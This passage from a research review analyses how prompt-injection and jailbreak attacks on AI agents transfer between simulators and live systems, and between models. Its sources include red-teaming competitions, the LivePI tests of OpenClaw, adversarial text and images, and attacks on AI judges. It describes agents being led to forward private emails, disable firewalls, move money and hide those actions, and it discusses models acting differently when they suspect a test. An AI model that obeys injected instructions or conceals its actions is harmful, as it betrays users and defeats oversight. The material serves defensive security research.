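Live tests are slow because each new repository takes one to two minutes to set up. GitInject therefore has an offline mode that reconstructs the text the model would receive and tests it on the model alone in under five seconds. Isbarov and colleagues refined an attack on GPT-4o offline and then checked it with a live run, the same sequence as in OpenAI's vending machine test. They do not report how many offline successes failed the live check, so their work does not provide a transfer rate either.

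### The same attacks in three simulators

Isbarov and colleagues also adapted ten GitHub attack tasks to three existing simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent (a benchmark of instructions planted in tool results) and ToolEmu (in which a language model simulates the tools). They combined each task with five models and two kinds of user request. Of the 100 combinations, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a matching live result.

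| Simulator | Worked in both | Worked only in the simulator | Worked only on GitHub | Failed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 10 | 47 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 |

The table gives a transfer rate from AgentDojo to GitHub:

transfer rate = 4 / (4 + 8) = 33%

With only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 14% to 61%. Each case gave the same verdict in all five simulator runs, so the eight failures reflect a real gap between the simulated and real environments rather than chance variation between runs.

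An attack's failure in AgentDojo was not strong evidence that it would fail on a live system. Of the 57 cases that failed in AgentDojo, 10 (18%) succeeded on GitHub. Cases that succeeded in AgentDojo had a higher success rate on GitHub, 33%, but the sample is too small to show that the difference is real.

Overall agreement is a misleading measure here. Results in InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched those on GitHub in 79.7% of cases, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, but only because every attack failed in InjecAgent and ToolEmu and most also failed on GitHub.

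Most of the missed attacks were due to the third factor, whether the action takes effect. A model in the simulator could follow the injected instruction and look for the saved token, but the simulated computer had no such file, so the search returned nothing. The false successes occurred because the simulators lacked GitHub's protected workspace and network rules.

These error rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Six of the ten tasks relied on details of GitHub's machines that the simulators lacked, and two relied on barriers that the simulators did not enforce. The 69 cases are variations on these ten tasks, so they provide less evidence than 69 independent cases would. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the three simulators were not designed for this purpose, and that adding the missing details would narrow the gap.

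### A production-like test of OpenClaw

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a complete agent in conditions close to ordinary use. They installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on a server and connected it to working email and chat accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They controlled all the accounts. They ran 169 attacks through seven channels with each of five models. The attacks' goals included forwarding a summary of private emails, switching off the firewall and transferring money.

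The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The channel affected the success rate more than the model did. All 15 attacks sent through group chats worked with every model, even when the sender had no permission to message the agent privately. Attacks by email worked 2% to 20% of the time. Attacks in a public web post always failed with four models and worked 20% of the time with the fifth.

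Zhao and colleagues traced the chat result to the OpenClaw harness, which labeled group members' messages as coming from the user but emails and web pages as tool results. A simulator that presented chat messages as tool results would probably have missed much of the risk. Group chats accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without group chats, the attack success rate against the model would have been 3 in 154, or about 2%.

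The researchers then added a filter on incoming text and a check on each action before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of harmless tasks, the controls interrupted only 9 of 899 actions. The researchers had designed the rules for these particular attacks, so new attacks might get through. Still, the result shows that a replica without the deployment's controls could greatly overstate an attacker's chances.

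*LivePI* does not measure how results differ between simulated and real environments, because Zhao and colleagues did not run the same attacks in a simulated copy. They also note that they did not repeat runs or report confidence intervals. Attacks through links to code repositories worked in at least half of cases with every model, but there were only four such cases per model.

### The case for simulation

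Builders of simulated environments give practical and ethical reasons for using them, and some also argue that their results are realistic. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu and asked people to review the failures it found. The reviewers judged that 68.8% would be valid failures in the real world. This early check measured how often simulated failures were realistic, but it could not count failures that never appeared in the simulation, which were ToolEmu's weakness in the GitHub comparison.

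*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why some live tests would be irresponsible. It studies AI agents that search the web and may believe unreliable pages. To test such an agent fully live, a researcher would have to push a harmful page up the public search rankings, where other people could find it. GitInject and *LivePI* avoided this problem by attacking only accounts that the researchers owned, but nobody can set up a private copy of the web and its search engines.

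Dong and colleagues insert one generated page among the real results of the agent's first search. The agent can search again, and everything else it sees is real. They built 300 test cases covering misinformation, advertising, and prompt injection, and ran them on 17 models. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a simple harness that searches once and then answers.

In this design the text always reaches the agent, so the rates mainly measure how the agent responds once a bad page appears. A real attacker would first have to get the page into the results. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked results came from content farms or similar sites, but this is not the chance that a particular attacker's page would appear. They also kept only test cases in which the page could mislead a baseline agent, which makes high success rates more likely.

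In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that their security tests have "strong transferability to real-world scenarios". DTap contains more than 50 simulated services, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. They attribute the transferability to the simulated tools, which have the same names, descriptions and input formats as the official ones or, where no official version exists, as widely used substitutes.

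The main DTap experiments tested whether attacks transfer from one simulated agent to another. The researchers refined attacks against a surrogate agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, then replayed the successful ones on eight other combinations of model and harness. Success rates for indirect attacks ranged from 17.7% to 55.7%. These results show that payloads can transfer between simulated agents, but because every attack ran inside DTap, they don't measure how often the attacks would work on the real Gmail or PayPal.

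DTap's design does make its claim more plausible for obedience. A model that sees the same tool descriptions in simulation and deployment is less likely to behave differently between them, so matching the descriptions should make measurements of obedience more accurate. But it does not reproduce the login checks and fraud controls that a real payment may have to pass, or the spam filter that may block a real email.

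### Training against attacks in a simulated web

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) compared a simulator with a real browser, but only for tasks without attacks. They trained a small web agent inside a world model, a language model that predicts the page each click or entry would produce. The agent first practiced ordinary tasks. In a second stage, it also faced an attacker that inserted misleading notices into pages.

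After the first stage, the researchers tested the agent in a real browser, Chromium, on 150 form-filling tasks that used pages from their own benchmark, not live websites. Strict success, which required a correctly submitted form, rose from 25.56% before training in the simulator to 44.44% after it.

Results in the simulator greatly overstated the agent's ability and understated how much it had learned. Another language model judged whether the agent had finished each simulated task, and the agent's completion rate rose only from 74.89% to 79.33%. Before training, about 31% of the agent's successes in the simulator were also successes in the browser. After the first stage, about 54% were.

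Part of the difference arose because the browser rejected badly formed actions that the world model had accepted. The agent made at least one such error in 132 of 450 browser runs before training and in 67 afterwards. The judge could also accept a wrong calculation, and the world model could display a value the agent had never entered.

Hashmi and colleagues measured every attack result inside the simulator. Over both stages of training, the agent's completion rate rose from 48.07% to 57.48% against attackers trained in the same project, and from 23.00% to 30.72% against Kimi-K3, a large model that took no part in the training. The researchers did not run the agent from the second stage in the browser, so it is unknown whether its added resistance would carry over.

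The simulator also altered the attacks. It was meant to show only notices that a real page might contain, and it softened or dropped requests that seemed implausible. When Kimi-K3 attacked, the requested notice appeared in 72% to 81% of runs. These changes could make an attacker look weaker than it would be on a page it controlled. But the simulator also sometimes removed a button the agent needed, which could make the attacker look stronger. It is unknown whether the simulator made attackers look weaker or stronger overall.

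### Models that suspect a test

A simulation that looks artificial might also change a model's behavior. A model that finds an almost empty mailbox or an obviously invented company may infer that it is being tested. It might then refuse an injected instruction that it would have followed in ordinary use, so the test would understate the risk. The test would overstate the risk if the model instead complied because it concluded that no real money or data was at stake. Either error could occur even if the replica's tools and permissions were accurate.

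None of the comparisons above isolates this effect. Isbarov and colleagues attribute their simulators' errors to missing files and missing barriers, and they did not test whether the models suspected the environment was fake. Live tests don't remove the problem, because a newly created repository or a freshly filled email account can also look artificial. Measuring the effect would require running the same attacks on the same model while changing only how realistic the environment looks.

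## Attacks moved from one model to another

An attacker may know what an agent does and which tools it has without knowing which model it runs. To measure how much this matters, researchers have taken attacks that worked on one model and replayed them on others in the same scenario. Most of the evidence comes from two public competitions. In the second, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked in 44% to 81% of tries on other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

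In these experiments the testers insert the payload themselves and simulate most of the tools, so the rates mainly measure whether the agent obeys.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, across 44 scenarios and 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read, so the results mix direct and indirect injection.

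Zou and colleagues then tried attacks found on one model against the others. They report three findings:

- Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the less robust ones too.
- Models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Examples are Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.
- Targets differed widely. Some models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were broadly vulnerable to attacks developed on other models.

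Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the rate at which attacks transfer from one model to another at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* concluded that attacks that work on one model "usually work on others too", which is too strong for a typical attack.

Even a low transfer rate gives little protection against someone with a stock of attacks. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. If each of ten attacks had only a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be

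1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

Real attacks are not independent, because similar ones tend to fail together, so a varied stock is worth more than a large one.

The finding about robust models is less certain because OpenAI's o3, one of the models whose attacks transferred best, joined the competition late. By then, participants could bring attacks that had already worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that the late start may have raised the success rate against o3. For the same reason, it may also have raised the transfer rate of attacks attributed to o3.

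Machine-optimized attacks also transferred better within a model family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, text optimized on a small Qwen model succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Related models can share weaknesses and still differ in robustness. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results from July 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%. These figures measure attack success, not transfer, but they show that models still differed widely in robustness a year after the competition.

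### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. For the transfer test, the organizers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these on the 13 original models and two others. Four models could not process images, so the organizers tested those only with the 2,449 attacks that did not need images.

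| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks in the test | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

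The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks because so few succeeded against it. The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 59% for the 44% rate and about 67% to 90% for the 81% rate. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the attacks share a scenario and so are not independent. In the main rounds, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

The evidence from Qwen3 VL is firmer because it rests on 276 attacks. Their success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 rounded to 0%, so at most one worked. The organizers published 95 of the Qwen attacks because none of those had worked on any closed model.

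In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Dziemian concludes that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* states more cautiously that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, but not the reverse. CAISI helped with the analysis, so its summary does not independently confirm Dziemian's conclusion.

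Dziemian's statement is plausible for someone who has all 44 attacks, but not for someone who has only one. The most resistant of the other models stopped 56% of them, so at most 44% can have worked on every model. Such attacks are also hard to find. Participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organizers also pooled the attacks from all sources. These succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These averages depend on the mix of attacks, most of which came from the weaker models, and they include each model's own attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% means about 67 successes. At least 22 of those came from its own 44 attacks, which succeeded at least 50% of the time when rerun. Attacks from other models therefore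 succeeded at most 45 times in 2,635 tries, or 1.7%.

The low rates for Claude Opus 4.5 are partly due to its replies to users. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the action during the competition, its reply met the remaining criteria only about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attacks counted as failures may therefore have caused the harm, and transfer rates would be higher for an attacker who did not care about being noticed.

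### Correcting for failed reruns

Suppose a set of attacks works again on 50% of tries on the source model and on 25% of tries on a target. Compared with a perfect 100%, the attacks seem to have lost 75 percentage points in the move. But 50 of those points disappear when the model stays the same. Randomness therefore accounts for two-thirds of the apparent loss, and the change of model for the other third. Expressed as a ratio, the change of model halves the success rate:

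corrected transfer = transfer rate / rerun rate = 25% / 50% = 50%

The ratio has a simple meaning. The rerun rate is E[p²] / E[p], where p is an attack's chance of working on the source. If q is its chance on the target, and runs are independent, the transfer rate is E[pq] / E[p], so

transfer rate / rerun rate = E[pq] / E[p²]

The ratio is 1 if every attack is as likely to work on the target as on the source, and one half if every attack is half as likely to work, however unreliable the attacks are.

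The ratio can also exceed 1. If the Claude Opus 4.5 attacks had a rerun rate of 60%, a success rate of 81% on another model would give a ratio of 1.35. The attacks would then succeed more often on the weaker model than on the one they first succeeded against.

The correction doesn't change the result for Qwen3 VL's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, because zero divided by any rerun rate is still zero. Differences in reliability also can't easily explain why attacks on robust models transferred better, because Dziemian and colleagues found that rerun rates for the Claude and GPT models were similar to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

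### Families of near-identical attacks

Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to turn each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They linked attacks with very similar lists and kept groups that spanned at least three scenarios. In the largest of the five groups, 63 attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 models. All 63 relied on persuading the agent that it was inside a simulation.

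The family's reach is smaller than these totals suggest. Each of its 63 attacks was recorded against one model in one scenario, so together they cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. One participant wrote all 63, so the coverage partly depends on where that person chose to try the template. The organizers do not report how often the template failed. Three of the other four groups also had a single author each, and nine people contributed to the remaining group.

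The 2025 competition provides a better measure of one such template, because Zou and colleagues report the share of all tested scenarios in which it worked. The attacker only had to insert a different harmful request. The template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

Reusable templates make an accurate replica less valuable, since an attacker can adapt a template without practicing on the target. But the figures come from older models, and developers can easily collect widely used templates and train models to resist them.

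### Which attacks the competitions reran

The Arena's transfer test included only attacks that had already succeeded, so it can't show how many attacks fail on a robust model but would work on a weaker one. An attacker who practiced only on the robust model would discard those attacks.

The origin of many of the attacks is also unclear. Participants could see an attack work on one model and then submit it against another. The organizers removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so identical text could enter the collection as an attack on two models. If someone refined an attack on three weak models and then used it to beat Claude Opus 4.5, the organizers' later runs on the weak models would repeat earlier successes but count as transfer from Claude Opus 4.5.

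Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants reusing attacks may have inflated the transfer rates. The effect could be largest for the most robust model, because a sensible attacker would try proven attacks on the hardest target. The organizers hid the models' names and gave each participant different labels, but participants could still learn which model resisted most. Success counts for several models began to rise faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found effective methods and were reusing them.

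Uneven attention from attackers is a less likely explanation for the differences in robustness. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate.

The organizers also switched off written-out reasoning for most of the models, unlike in many deployed agents. Kimi K2 was the only model tested both ways, and 35% of the pooled attacks succeeded against it without reasoning, compared with 30% with reasoning. The competition's figures may therefore be somewhat too high for deployed agents that reason before acting, but a single comparison is a weak basis for any adjustment.

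### TRAP: every attack on every model

Korgul, Yang and colleagues avoided the selection problem in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026) by running the same attacks on every model. They built 630 injections from 18 ordinary tasks and 35 templates, and placed them in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. They did not adapt any attack to a particular model, so a transfer rate here is the share of one model's successful attacks that also worked on another.

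| Model | Successful attacks out of 630 | Average share that also worked on each other model | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 67% |

Some of the counts and averages in the table follow from the published percentages for pairs of models.

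Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The figures support this, but much of the asymmetry arises because far fewer attacks worked on GPT-5 than on DeepSeek-R1. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, about 71 (88.8%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those 71 make up 26.0% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Even if all 80 had worked on both models, the transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 would have been only 80 / 273 = 29.3%.

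Comparing the overlap with chance removes the asymmetry between the two directions of transfer. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 35 attacks (80 × 273 / 630) would be expected to work on both. About twice that many did, whichever model is treated as the source. The same attacks therefore tend to work on different models, and the few that beat GPT-5 were mostly among the many that beat weaker models.

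Part of that overlap may come from the pages rather than the persuasive text. Buttons worked far better than links, and 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5 used buttons. If half of all the injections used buttons, their higher success rate alone would raise the expected overlap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 35 to about 47. Differences between the tasks could explain some of the rest.

Attacks that succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick transferred about as well as those that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7. Maverick completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks on it probably failed because it was not capable enough to carry them out, rather than because it was robust. When few attacks succeed against a model, whatever the reason, those few can work against many other models.

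TRAP also shows that practice on a robust model would miss many attacks that work on a more vulnerable one. Of the 550 attacks that failed on GPT-5, about 202 (37%) worked on DeepSeek-R1. Of the 357 that failed on DeepSeek-R1, only about 9 (3%) worked on GPT-5. Failure on DeepSeek-R1, the more vulnerable model, was therefore much stronger evidence of failure on GPT-5 than the reverse.

### When practice is too easy

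A vulnerable practice model also gives an attacker little reason to improve attacks. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an automated search for hidden instructions that make AI reviewers rate a research paper more highly. Instructions refined on GPT-5 raised scores by 2.23 points on GPT-5, 2.72 on DeepSeek-Chat and 2.19 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On DeepSeek, the starting instructions already produced an average score of 9.90, so the search stopped after an average of 1.1 rounds. The resulting instructions raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points. They had barely changed from the starting version, so comparing them with the instructions refined on GPT-5 is partly a comparison of unrefined and refined attacks.

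Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content, show the same pattern. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on a 70-billion-parameter model worked on an 8-billion-parameter model in 92.0% of cases, with four tries allowed. Attacks moved to a 120-billion-parameter model succeeded much less often. But attacks developed on an open model also transferred at high rates to closed commercial models, so practice on a less protected model can still help an attacker.

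### Attacks tailored to one model

In the nine-defender experiment by Wallace and colleagues, attacks tailored to one model did not always work on the others. This seems to conflict with the competition results, but a competition can produce attacks that work on many models while a trained attacker produces attacks that don't, because competitors and trained attackers are rewarded for different things.

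GPT-Red earned a reward for beating one particular model and gained nothing if the attack also worked on others. Facing many defenders with different strengths also pushed it to look for weaknesses specific to each one. In the 2025 competition, by contrast, prizes depended partly on the total number of successful attacks, so a participant whose attack worked on one model had good reason to try it on all the others.

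Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose model A has two kinds of weakness. Attacks on the kind it shares with model B work on B 90% of the time, and attacks on the kind peculiar to A work on B 10% of the time. If 40% of the attacks found on A exploit shared weaknesses, the transfer rate is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%

If a different search finds mostly peculiar weaknesses, and only 10% of its attacks exploit shared ones, the rate is

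0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%

The two models are the same in both cases, so a transfer rate depends on how the attacks were found as well as on the pair of models. A rate from a competition may not apply to an attacker who tunes each payload to a single replica.

The results also overlap more than they first appear to. At a transfer rate of 44% to 81%, between 19% and 56% of attacks still fail on a given model. GPT-Red also found at least one general method, which imitates the target's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues report that this method works reliably against a wide range of models. Arena participants used it too, and its 4.3% success rate was the highest of any strategy in the competition.

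In the Arena's transfer test, attacks using this method succeeded 27% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 30% for the leading attacks. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may expect reasoning in different formats. If so, the method transfers better than any particular wording of it, and an attacker who rewrote the wording for each model would see a smaller drop in success rate than the replayed attacks did. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports this kind of skill transfer in an attacker that was trained against one model and found successful attacks on others without further training.

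## Attacks computed on open surrogate models

People wrote the attacks in the two competitions, but a computer can also search for text or images that make a model misbehave. The most direct searches use the model's internal calculations, which companies do not reveal for closed models. An attacker may therefore run the search on an open-weight model, then try the result on the closed one.

Published success rates for attacks computed on open surrogate models range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as a success, such as a forbidden answer or a harmful action, and in how many attempts they allowed.

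### The 2023 chatbot attacks

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that text found automatically on open models could get closed chatbots to answer requests they normally refuse. The team computed the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and meant each text to work with many different requests. They tested the attacks with 388 harmful requests.

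| Target | Request alone | Best single text | At least one of four texts worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

For PaLM 2, the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The 66.0% success rate therefore includes any request for which at least one of up to 32 answers was harmful.

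These tests concern chat answers. The attacker is the user, types the text directly and reads the reply, and no tool does anything.

### One attempt and many

The last column of the table measures what someone can achieve by trying every text, which is different from how well one text transfers. Suppose a transferred attack has a 5% chance of working on each attempt, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one works is

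1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

One paper could report 5% and another 40% for the same attack on the same model.

As with the competition attacks, real attempts are rarely independent. On GPT-4, the four texts tended to fail on the same requests. Three of them worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If their successes had been independent, at least one of those three would have worked on 65% of requests, but even with the fourth included, at least one text worked on only 47%.

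An attack that is tried several times also needs a baseline with the same number of tries. If a model answers a forbidden request 1% of the time without any attack, ten independent tries produce at least one answer about 10% of the time. Comparing ten tries with an attack to one try without it would attribute to the attack answers that repetition alone produces.

Later papers show how much the number of attempts matters:

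- In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), attacks prepared on surrogates worked on OpenAI's o1-preview at most 14% of the time with one shot, and up to 56% with many.
- In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), an attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat succeeded 72.7% of the time when limited to a single query. The ordinary version, which used 2.9 queries on average, always succeeded.
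- *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports success rates of 90% to 100% on five models for an attack developed on Grok-3, with up to ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance, 21% per try would be enough to reach 90%.

Repeating a transferred attack doesn't always make it work. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that a transferred attack with 100 restarts succeeded almost every time on Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but never on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus.

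The success rate over many attempts is the right measure for someone attacking a chatbot directly, who sees each reply and can stop at the first success. Someone who plants a payload in a single document can try only one text, which the agent may read only once. That attacker could plant ten payloads, but could not see which had worked, and ten strange messages are easier to notice than one.

### A test on 13 open models

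In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the 2023 method on 13 open models. They computed three new texts for each group of surrogates and averaged the results, so that one unusually effective text would not skew them. They measured how much adding each text to the requests increased the share of harmful answers.

The attacks transferred inconsistently. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, all trained with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned safe behavior only by imitating examples were much more vulnerable.

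Texts computed on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Poor transfer only partly explains this, because even texts computed directly on the larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by just 4 percentage points on average.

The two papers are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 but saw little effect on GPT-4. They used a more varied set of requests and judged the answers with a classifier, whereas the 2023 method looked for particular phrases. They claim only that the method does not reliably find texts that transfer to the robust models, not that no such texts exist.

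They left closed models out of their main analysis because outsiders did not know which filters and instructions surrounded them, and because the companies might have patched them. Zou and colleagues had shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

### Images

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with images in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text, and computed images intended to make a model answer harmful requests. Every image worked on the models used to compute it but had little or no effect on others, even when the models shared an image-processing component or an underlying language model. Computing one image against eight models at once also made no difference.

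Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, three target models started from the same components as the source model and differed only in having extra training data. The image raised their score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the source model was 87.5%.

In another test, the researchers computed an attack image on a model and then kept training it. When training had lasted three times as long, the image produced a score of about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack. An earlier version of the target can therefore be a poor surrogate for this kind of attack.

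Attack images computed against eight models closely related to the target transferred strongly in most cases, but an outsider attacking a closed commercial model would rarely have eight such models.

Two papers report more success. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to images that fitted the surrogate too closely, and reports much better transfer with a method designed to avoid this. In *GAMBIT* (2026), images that had jailbroken GPT-4o kept a high success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2-vision and Qwen2.5-VL. But those images contain puzzles for the model to solve, so they work through their meaning, much as written attacks do. They were also developed on a closed model instead of an open surrogate.

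The image methods available in 2024 rarely produced attacks that worked beyond close relatives of the surrogate, though Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible. The evidence is weaker for a general rule that text attacks transfer and image attacks don't. Schaeffer and colleagues drew that contrast using the 2023 chatbot results, but Meade and colleagues found that automatically computed text often failed to transfer too.

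### From one Qwen model to 45 others

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared text attacks on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and tested them, without adapting them, on a wide range of 45 other chat models. Each test used 169 attacks covering different combinations of topic, setting and technique. Another language model judged whether the answers were unsafe.

| Target | Success rate |
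|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% |
| Nine closed models, average | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, the lowest open model | 24.0% |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B, the highest open model | 67.7% |
| 36 open models, average | 46.5% |

The group averages are calculated from each model's published results. With 169 attacks, a rate near 20% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the difference between the two Claude models could be due to chance.

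*JailBound* calls these figures transfer success rates, but they are attack success rates on the target, because they include attacks that failed on the surrogate. They also include any success the prompts would have had before the search refined them. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the starting prompts worked 21.4% of the time, and those refined on the Qwen surrogate worked 41.2% of the time. The paper gives this baseline only for open models, so it is unclear how much of the 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from refinement on the surrogate.

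The attacks worked only slightly better within the same model family, succeeding 47.6% of the time on average against other Qwen models and 46.1% against the remaining open models. In the 2025 competition, by contrast, models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) also found that small models were useful stand-ins for larger ones in the same family. However, that paper tested which existing jailbreaks to choose, and a good choice of technique may transfer even when a finely tuned text does not.

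Results on the surrogate were a poor guide to which search method would transfer better. Wu and colleagues compared two methods, and the one that did better on the Qwen surrogate did worse on all 45 targets. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, its attacks succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the other method.

### Injections against AI judges

Some organizations use language models to grade essays, review code or compare answers. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested injections meant to change the model's verdict. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. These tests are closer to indirect injection than the chatbot tests are, because the payload can sit in material submitted for grading. But the judge only returns a verdict and has no tools.

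The researchers used three small open models and two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They call the closed models frontier models, although both are now old. Across four types of attack, transfer rates were 50.5% to 62.6% between open models and 22.4% to 35.2% from open to closed models.

Only one of the four types came from an automated search. Its results show how much depended on the source and how much on the target:

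| Where the attack came from | Success on open models | Success on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on the target | 68.1% | 44.3% |
| Moved from an open model | 58.3% | 35.2% |
| Moved from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus | 52.1% | 31.8% |

Even attacks developed directly on the closed models worked less than half the time, so most of the drop from 58.3% to 35.2% occurred because those models are harder to attack. Practicing on another closed model didn't help, since attacks transferred between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse than those from open models.

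The other three types used fixed patterns, and their transfer rates between open models were within about one percentage point of their ordinary success rates on those models. The basic injection, for example, worked 61.4% of the time overall and 62.6% of the time when it had succeeded on another open model. Success on one open model was therefore almost no help in predicting whether an attack would work on another.

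### Agents' choice of tools

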